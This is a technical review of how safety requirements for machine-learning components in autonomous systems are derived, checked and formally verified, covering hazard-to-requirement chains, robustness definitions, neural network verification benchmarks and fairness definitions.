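A further theorem concerns a procedure that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models violated, and then picks one of them at random for each use. With high probability, the average loss over these random picks meets every training requirement. The theorem assumes that some single model satisfies practically all requirements by a margin, and that training comes close to the best possible model for whatever weights the procedure chooses. Developers of large networks have no general way to confirm the second assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover unseen requirements.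 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before its success extends to the rest of 𝒯, except in restricted cases such as a finite set of candidate models whose losses are known exactly.

All of the guarantees are relative to 𝒯, which somebody has to construct. People write requirements with past accidents, laws and each other's requirements in mind, so in practice the requirements aren't independent draws from a distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them, but warn that the agent and the model may share blind spots. If 𝒯 contains no requirement about people in wheelchairs, a detector can miss every person in a wheelchair and still pass every test.

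## How is a safety requirement derived from a hazard?

Safety engineers start from a *hazard*, a situation that can lead to harm, and derive numerical requirements from it step by step until a developer can test them. For a car that has to obey stop signs, one hazard is entering a junction without stopping. The requirements derived from this hazard include how many pictures of stop signs in heavy rain the training data needs.

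Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that together cover this chain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander et al., 2026) addresses the autonomous system as a whole. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) describes AMLAS, which addresses a single learned component.

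### From the hazard to the component

SACE has eight stages and runs alongside a developer's ordinary safety process. Engineers describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios there, and write a *safe operating concept*, which specifies what the system must do to prevent harm in those scenarios. They then break the concept down into requirements for subsystems, one tier at a time. The later stages cover the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification.

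The requirements at each tier must preserve the intent of the tier above. Lower tiers also introduce new requirements, because design choices create new hazards. Suppose a lane-keeping system fills gaps in its camera data by extrapolating from earlier frames. It may then steer along a lane that has since curved away, so the design needs a time limit on extrapolation.

SACE takes the definition of "safe enough" as an input, along with the legal and ethical judgements behind it. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver.

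Even the first steps from hazard to requirement can produce a long list. When the US road-safety agency NHTSA analysed a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, it derived five safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. One of its methods was systems-theoretic process analysis, a way to find control actions that would be unsafe even if no part were broken.

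In the car industry, three standards cover this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and correct code miss a sign in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a safety lifecycle for AI components. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how the three connect. Analysis of the vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 supplies the safety requirements for the AI system, which its developers then refine under ISO/PAS 8800. Each refined requirement must trace back to one of the original requirements, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of poor performance. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for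 the vehicle.

### From the component to the model and the data

AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first three with the same stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Since the camera sees each sign in many frames, they work out how many correct frames the car's decision software needs. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how far away detection has to begin.

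| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example | Main guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than an agreed number of stop signs per 1,000 miles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, SACE |
| Component | Detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames within 80 metres | AMLAS stage 1, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage | AMLAS stage 2, ISO/PAS 8800 |
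| Data | Include images of every viable combination of those conditions | AMLAS stage 3, ISO/PAS 8800 |

Two other component requirements limit false detections to under 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. Neither work gives the agreed number of misses per 1,000 miles, so readers cannot check whether the 95% figure follows from it.

The step from component to model is easier to check. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the signs. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs, boxes them perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, which meets the model requirement. But it misses 10% of the signs, and the component requirement allows only 5%. According to both works, developers must justify the 0.90 against all three component requirements. This example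 suggests that they could not, and that they would need a separate limit on missed signs.

A requirement can also be badly worded. In his version of the rule on false detections, Hawkins writes that, where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99%". He presumably means that the component must report no sign with a probability above 99%. Read literally, the sentence allows a false detection in 98% of frames. In a formal notation, he would have had to choose between the two meanings.

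Paterson and colleagues set out four kinds of data requirement. *Relevance* means that the images resemble what the car's camera will see, *accuracy* concerns the labels, *balance* concerns the number of examples of each sign, and *completeness* concerns the range of conditions. The data for the final check follow different rules. People outside the development team assemble them and deliberately over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk.

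In Hawkins's example, the images come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that are not used in Britain, but this does not add the British signs that are not used in Germany. They also merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the class sizes, which changes what the model learns to recognise. Completeness is harder still, because the six conditions have three or four values each, giving 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across the dataset's 43 types of sign. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, and the developers generate synthetic images to fill gaps, but the requirement does not specify how many images each combination needs or how many gaps are acceptable.

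### The missing link

In the stop-sign example, the numbers at each level look plausible, but no calculation connects them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in published safety cases for automated driving. One safety case contains both a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim about how many images of traffic lights a detector gets right, but doesn't show how the second affects the first. To close this gap, they propose a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

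ISCaP starts from a limit on the probability of a crash that a perception error causes. Engineers divide this limit among *hazardous misperception patterns*, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it. For each pattern the probability is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

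Only the middle factor depends much on the detector. Engineers split it further by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes. They then express it in terms of single-frame errors, which developers can measure on a test set.

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern, a stopped car ahead. The detector processes ten laser scans a second in a car that travels at up to 40 km/h. From physics and simulation, the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. It therefore takes at least 14 misses to cause a crash, out of at most 55 frames during the approach. If p is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

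Σ (from l = 14 to 55) C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. The team measured p on a public set of driving data and added a margin for sampling error.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

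The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but there were only 67 frames of them. The margin of error is so wide that these scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, although they make up only about 4% of driving. The easiest way to lower the calculated risk would be to collect more crowded scenes, without changing the detector. An overall accuracy score would not have shown the need for them.

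The final bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. The real rate should be much lower, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every 14 misses. But the bound is far too loose to show that the car is safe.

The weakest assumption is that misses in different frames are independent, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector misses an unusual vehicle once, it will probably miss that vehicle in every frame. Suppose the detector always missed one stopped car in 1,000. The measured miss rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance of 14 misses would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the bound for all scenes together. Salay and colleagues plan to extend ISCaP with a separate formula for such vehicles, but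 it would help only if somebody had identified them.

### A requirement for lane centring

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, trace a hazard through to numerical requirements for a single model. Their system steers a car along the centre of its lane on a US highway. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller turns the wheel. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

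The top-level requirement is that the car must stay within a safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The perception system may account for 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of that. Its error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, and the tracker must not extrapolate for more than 0.94 seconds. The extrapolation limit is equivalent to 94 frames without a detection, which implies 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

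An EARS requirement for the model might be that when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker. It would not specify how accurate the positions must be, how often they may be wrong or for how long. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with a field for each of these limits. The examples below use the numbers from the perception requirement.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
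|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | On a highway in sunshine, |
| Condition | The situation in which it applies | when lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | the error in sideways position |
| Relation | How the quantity must compare with the limit | shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The limit | 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The number of frames to consider | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
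| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | with a probability of failure below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | (left for later work) |

The last field, confidence, needs more work. The paper uses it to mean two different things, uncertainty about the requirement and how often the condition must hold (for instance, at least 90% of the time). A rule that may fail 10% of the time cannot also have a failure probability of a few in a billion.

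Shahbeigi and colleagues say that their template goes beyond FRET, but FRET could already express part of this rule:

`whenever (lateral_error > 0.66) Perception shall within 143 ticks satisfy (lateral_error <= 0.66)`

At the time, FRET could not express the probability. According to Mavridou and colleagues, none of its 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing allowed one. Their probability field has since filled much of this gap, although an engineer still has to convert a budget per hour into a probability for each response. Chakraborty and colleagues list probability among the current fields, but not confidence, so an engineer who wants to state how much test evidence supports a number has to do so outside the formula.

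### Do the numbers follow?

The case study ends with four requirements for the model:

- accuracy of at least 0.889
- recall (the share of real markings that the model finds) above 0.910
- precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995
- a mean squared position error below "0.66 m"

The accuracy figure comes from a model in which errors persist from frame to frame. An initial error probability p grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and the "cumulative failure probability" over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that p must be below 0.027. They do not give the formula, and the bound on p depends heavily on what "cumulative" means.

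| Possible meaning | Largest allowed p |
|---|---|
| The error probability after 143 steps of growth, p × 1.05¹⁴³ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The product of all 143 growing probabilities | 0.027 |
| The same product, with no probability allowed above 1 | 0.24 |

Growth of 5% per frame multiplies a probability by about 1,070 over 143 frames. On the first reading, an initial probability of 0.027 would grow to 29, which is impossible. The second reading reproduces the published figure, so the team probably used it. It represents the chance that all 143 frames fail, but the individual "probabilities" exceed 1 from the 76th frame on. Correcting this gives the third reading, on which nearly one frame in four may be wrong. The paper gives no evidence for the factor of 1.05.

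Shahbeigi and colleagues then set a looser target than the 0.027 bound. Their target accuracy of 0.889 allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the bound. They say they balanced the bound against safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results, but they give no figures for either. Such safeguards could justify a looser target, as the tracker does in Salay and colleagues' example, where the calculation includes the tracker's effect.

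The recall and precision targets do not restore the bound. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the model finds 907 markings, misses 89 and reports four that do not exist. Its recall is 0.911, its precision 0.996 and its accuracy 0.907, so it meets all three targets with an error rate of 9.3%. The accuracy target is redundant, because any model that meets the other two has an accuracy of at least 0.906.

Accuracy also fails to capture one of the hazards in the case study. On a stretch of road without markings, a model that reports none is correct in every frame, but the tracker has nothing to follow. Shahbeigi and colleagues sensibly handle this at the component level by limiting runs of frames without a detection, whether or not the model is correct. However, they appear to assume that frames are independent when they convert this limit into a rate of 0.798, since 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The growth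 model for the accuracy target assumes instead that one error makes the next more likely.

The position requirement has a simpler fault. It limits the mean squared error, which is measured in square metres, to 0.66. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres allowed. The intended limit may have been 0.44 square metres, the square of 0.66 metres. Even that would allow a model to have no error in nine frames out of ten and an error of two metres in the tenth. Over an hour, the bad frames could be consecutive, so the position could be two metres wrong for six minutes.

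The budget's units are also a problem. An hour contains about 2,500 stretches of 143 frames. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each stretch, according to the text, the expected number of failures is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times what the perception requirement allows.

The upper part of the chain does better on these checks. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation of the 0.66 metres and the 143 frames to a later paper, but the perception requirement limits both the size and the duration of an error, which together determine whether the car leaves its lane. Engineers can test it directly by recording the position error and looking for runs longer than 143 frames. The paper's rule that developers must eliminate any failure they can reproduce is also sound, because a model with a good average can still fail every time on a particular stretch of road. The four figures for the model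 do not follow from the argument given, and another team would be unwise to adopt them as safe thresholds.

### Why testing alone cannot confirm the target

One might hope to skip the derivation and test the car until it has shown a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%:

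T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

That is about 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night, all with the same model, would need more than three years without a failure. One failure would raise the required driving time to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

Engineers can also gain confidence in conventional software from techniques such as static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and formal verification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that many of these techniques do not transfer to learned models and that equivalents are missing or unfinished.

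A figure such as a recall of 0.910 takes far less testing to verify. If a model finds the markings in 32 independent images without a miss, developers can be 95% confident that its recall is above 0.91. They therefore want component targets, but these are useful only if somebody can calculate from them how often the car will fail.

As with the pedestrian brake, that calculation depends mainly on how errors cluster, which an error rate does not measure. At an accuracy of 0.889, the chance that all 143 frames in a given run are wrong is about 10⁻¹³⁶ if errors are independent, and 11.1% if one error guarantees the next 142. A requirement for the lane detector therefore needs to limit how long errors last, and this has to be tested on continuous drives because separate images cannot show an error's duration.

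### What the methods leave open

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed research on such requirements in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They found that neither SACE nor AMLAS explains in detail how to write a safety requirement for a learned component, judge whether it is good enough or show that it traces back to the system's requirements. Hawkins helped create both methods, which makes the criticism more credible.

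The survey describes several other gaps. Robustness has no generally accepted formal definition, and most work on it covers particular disturbances, such as image noise, but not the wider operating context. Standard measures such as recall do not directly measure safety, because the same miss can be harmless on an empty road and fatal on a busy one. Researchers often ask for data that are correct, sufficient and consistent, but these words mean little without a benchmark, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that provides one. Labels are another source of error. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

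Paterson and colleagues, writing about AMLAS itself, leave similar questions open: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds, and how to check that requirements remain valid throughout a system's life.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions for traceability. They recommend *satisfaction arguments*, which apply the satisfaction relation at every level of the chain by explaining why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. The lane-centring study shows why a traceability link alone is not enough. Its traceability table links the accuracy target of 0.889 to a component requirement and to the paragraph meant to justify it, but that paragraph derives a limit of 0.973.

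## What does a robustness requirement say?

A robustness requirement limits how much a model's output may change when its input changes slightly. The basic formal version is *local robustness*. A model f is locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the requirement covers. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel value. If ε is 2/255, each pixel can independently become up to two steps brighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

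Like Hu and colleagues' requirements, the formula compares the model only with itself, so engineers also need an accuracy target.

### A worked example and its variants

Suppose a classifier takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "brake" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5. If each reading can change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε, when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the answer stays "brake" if each reading changes by less than 0.5.

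That limit depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, it is 1.5/√5, or about 0.67. A value of ε therefore means little unless the requirement also specifies the distance measure.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four requirements that researchers call robustness. The table applies them to the braking classifier with ε = 0.4. For the last requirement, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score s into a probability.

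| Variant | What must hold for every x′ within ε of x | The braking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | The answer stays the same | Holds: the score stays at 0.3 or above |
| Bounded change | The output changes by at most δ | Fails for δ = 1: the score can change by 1.2 |
| Lipschitz | The output changes by at most L times the distance from x to x′ | Holds for L = 3 |
| Minimum confidence | The probability of the correct class stays above η | Holds for η = 0.52 but fails for η = 0.6: it can fall to 57% |

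Some of these requirements imply others. A Lipschitz limit L guarantees a bounded change with δ = εL, and a minimum confidence above one half guarantees the same class. But neither "same class" nor "bounded change" implies the other. In the table, "same class" holds while "bounded change" fails. At the input (0.5, 0.9) with ε = 0.1, "bounded change" holds but "same class" fails, because the score is 0.1 and can change by at most 0.3, which is enough to reverse the answer.

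Depending on the requirement chosen, a supplier could truthfully describe the same network as highly robust or barely robust. Casadio and colleagues trained a small network on images of traffic signs with a method that encourages Lipschitz robustness. The network satisfied bounded change for 97% of the test images, same class for 4.5% and the Lipschitz requirement for none. Their version of "same class" also requires the answer to be correct.

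Casadio and colleagues also distinguish between whether a requirement holds and how often an ordinary user would see it fail. In their tests, random changes to images within ε never violated bounded change and violated minimum confidence less than 2% of the time. The damaging changes are rare, and an attacker has to search for them. Whether a safety requirement should cover them depends on whether the hazard analysis includes an attacker.

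### How verifiers handle a network

Most networks that researchers verify are linear in pieces. Their usual building block, the ReLU, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the whole network is a single linear function and the calculation above works. However, n undecided ReLUs can give 2ⁿ combinations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on robust networks, cites a proof that complete verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

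Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by *branch and bound*. For example, a network might output ReLU(x) − x + 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, with the requirement that the output stay positive. Simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.9, which is too low to prove this, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the ReLU returns x, so the output is exactly 0.1. For x < 0, it returns 0, so the output is 0.1 − x, which is above 0.1. The output is positive in both cases, which proves the requirement. On a large network, the verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose.

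In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) call a method *complete* if it can always reach a definite answer. Plain interval arithmetic is incomplete because it may have to return "unknown".

Engineers pass the requirement to the verifier in a common format, VNN-LIB. A query describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. For the braking classifier with ε = 0.4, the main part of a query in version 2.0 would be:

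```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.4))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.9))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The first four assertions keep each reading within 0.4 of its original value, and the last requires a score of zero or less. No input satisfies all five, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", which means the classifier is robust at this input.

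Version 1.0 of the format had no precise grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible variants. It also gave no way to specify the type of number. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every step. A proof about exact numbers may therefore not hold for the rounded calculation in the car. The word `real` in the query allows a verifier to ignore rounding, which version 2.0 otherwise forbids.

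### What the 2026 competition could prove

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

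The table gives the winner's results on five of the 24 sets of queries.

| Network | Parameters | What may change | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
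| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, with ε from 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the queries unresolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The type of network, its training and the range of allowed inputs also matter. For example, if only one pixel can change, most ReLUs probably stay on the same side of zero.

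The people who propose the queries choose their difficulty, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. Almost a third of the queries concern sentence-classifying networks with about 4,000 parameters. Some query sets also cannot expose a faulty verifier. The tool ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The proposers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have received full marks on that set. They warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

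Dolcetti and colleagues object that the models verified so far are unlike those used in practice, since large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. The VGG-16 result extends verification to a larger network, but language models of that size still have at least a thousand times as many parameters.

### One run or two

A robustness requirement compares the model's behavior on x with its behavior on x′, so it relates two runs of the system. A requirement that relates two or more runs is called a *hyperproperty*. By contrast, the rule that a car must brake within two time steps after a pedestrian comes close applies to each run separately, and a recording of a single drive can show that the car broke it.

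Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, add a qualification. In local robustness x is fixed, so f(x) is a known answer such as "stop sign". The requirement then becomes an ordinary rule about single runs: every input within ε must produce "stop sign". *Global robustness* lets both inputs vary:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

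*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) points out that a single execution cannot reveal a violation of this requirement. To check the requirement, engineers join two copies of the network and verify the pair as one larger network. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB supports this with the keyword `equal-to`, which specifies that both copies are the same network. The same method can check that an output never falls as an input rises.

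The distinction matters because local proofs cover only the inputs somebody chose. Proofs for 10,000 test images guarantee nothing about the image a car's camera takes tomorrow, unless it lies within ε of one of them. Global robustness would cover tomorrow's image, but useful classifiers hardly ever satisfy it. The braking classifier outputs "brake" at (0.51, 1) and "don't brake" at (0.49, 1), and every classifier that divides a continuous range of inputs has such pairs of nearby inputs with different outputs. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), only very artificial functions are globally robust, because they need a strip of width ε between the classes, and either output must be acceptable within that strip.

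Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only where the model is confident:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

With ε = 0.4, the braking classifier's score can change by at most 1.2, and a score of 1.2 corresponds to a confidence of 77%. The classifier therefore satisfies the requirement for κ = 0.77, meaning that no answer with a higher confidence can flip. Their tool can search for the lowest such κ, and they demonstrated it on four networks. This guarantee is more useful for new inputs, but it still doesn't show that confident answers are correct.

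### Rain, glare and wheelchairs

A small ε captures little of the variation caused by rain, glare or a person in a wheelchair. Seshia asks whether the pixel changes in robustness tests can occur in practice, and what happens when a large change in the pixels leaves the scene essentially the same. If the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 20/255, the new image is far outside the range for ε = 2/255. Raising ε to 20/255 would include that image, but also every noise pattern of the same strength. A verifier would have to rule out errors on all of these patterns, although a camera would produce hardly any of them.

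One reply is to change the scene instead of the pixels. Seshia calls this *semantic robustness*. If s and s′ are similar descriptions of a scene and R is a program that turns a description into an image, then

s ≈ s′ implies f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

One example in the competition is a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for variation in the surroundings. The verifier treats both networks as one, so the input is four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The winner settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one violation. As with the simulated pedestrians in Seshia's search for detector errors, the proofs cover only images the second network can generate, so they don't cover rain if that network's training data contained none.

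A change with physical meaning can still be tiny. In the MetaRoom queries, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 36 km/h covers in a microsecond. The 93 proofs at that scale are an achievement in verification, but they are poor evidence that a system would be robust on a moving robot.

Meaning is also hard to capture in a requirement for text. The competition's sentence classifiers recognise, among other things, users asking a chatbot whether it is human. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all the results. The winner proved 418 of these boxes safe and found violations in 662. But a box also contains points that match no sentence, so a violation doesn't prove that any rewording would fool the classifier.

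Hu and colleagues use human performance as the standard, which covers frost and blur, though with tests rather than proofs. No small or gradual change turns a picture of someone walking into one of someone in a wheelchair, so none of these methods helps much with that case, and somebody has to list it and others like it.

### Splitting the operational design domain

In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose such a list. They divide the ODD into *partial operational domains* (PODs), each a subset of the conditions, such as a highway in sunshine or the same highway in rain. They specify the PODs in which each performance requirement applies, and together the PODs must cover the whole ODD. Robustness then means meeting the performance requirements that apply in each POD, so good results in sunshine cannot make up for bad ones in rain. This definition does not use ε.

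Engineers start from one POD, vary one attribute at a time and merge the results into a tree. Merging can hide missing requirements. For example, if one POD covers rain by day and another covers sunshine by night, the merged tree lists rain, sunshine, day and night. It may look complete even though nobody has written a requirement for rain at night.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply *situation coverage* to camera faults. Situation coverage measures how many of the possible combinations of conditions a set of tests or requirements includes. They start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade a camera and keep those that affect the brightness or position of pixels. Their table has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interaction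 with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states, so a lens scratch can be absent, low or high. Every feasible combination within a group becomes a POD, which they attach to a requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under all conditions in POD 1 (a camera with no faults from use).

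The five groups produce 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total. This number is manageable only because the grids do not combine factors from different groups. For example, scratches belong to the use group and low light belongs to the environment group, so no grid combines a scratched lens with low light. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations. The team leaves finding ways to pick out the most critical PODs to future work.

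The definitions of the states cause another difficulty. The paper describes a "high" scratch as one that impairs object detection, so a requirement that the detector work normally in that state contradicts the definition. Defining the states by a physical measure, such as the share of the lens that scratches cover, would avoid the contradiction.

The study is a position paper with no experiment, and its expert judgements are illustrations. It leaves out irregular effects such as reflections that create ghost images, and it covers cameras rather than people, so wheelchairs would need a separate grid. There was little evidence for the wider approach when *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) criticised earlier work for not measuring whether such tests find faults, and the position paper does not measure this either.

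### Who chooses ε, and on what evidence?

In practice, the person who trains or verifies the network usually chooses ε. Casadio and colleagues list ε and the measure of distance among the decisions an engineer must make, but they give no method for deriving ε from a hazard. Some competition entries set ε by difficulty. For one set of power-grid queries, the proposers adjusted the size of the changes according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes for a good contest, but it gives no evidence of how much the load on a real grid varies.

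Output thresholds can have the same weakness. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) looks for the strictest threshold at which each network passes verification. The result describes the network but doesn't show how large a change in the control signal the drone can tolerate.

Measuring the disturbance would give better evidence. If each sensor in the braking example can be wrong by up to 0.3, ε should be 0.3, and the classifier's limit of 0.5 leaves a margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes *certification*, in which a program computes a radius around a given input within which the classifier's answer cannot change. An engineer can compare that radius with the measured error. For a camera, a team could photograph an unchanging scene many times and record how much each pixel varies. These measurements would justify an ε for sensor noise while the camera stays in the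 same condition, but not an ε for rain.

Choosing a large ε to be safe has a drawback. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks of the same design, trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| ε | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The larger ε protects against stronger disturbances, but the network trained for it misclassifies 43% of ordinary images instead of 16%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error would cause harm. The engineers responsible for the hazard analysis can judge that better than the verification team.

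## What does a fairness requirement say, and who chooses it?

A fairness requirement limits how a system's decisions may differ between groups of people or between individuals. A system usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness, because several common ones contradict each other whenever the groups differ in the outcome that the system predicts. By contrast, a stable enough network can satisfy all the variants of robustness at a given input.

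### Five definitions

Suppose a bank approves loan applicants when a model predicts that they will repay. Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts repayment, and A is the applicant's group, a or b. The sign ∣ means "given".

| Requirement | Formula | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=b) | Both groups have the same approval rate |
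| Equalised odds | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1 | People who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default |
| Equal predictive value | P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, A=b) | Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups |
| Individual fairness | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′), for all x and x′ | Applicants who are similar receive similar scores |
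| Counterfactual fairness | P(Ŷ(a)=1 ∣ X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(b)=1 ∣ X=x, A=a) | An applicant would have had the same chance of approval as a member of the other group |

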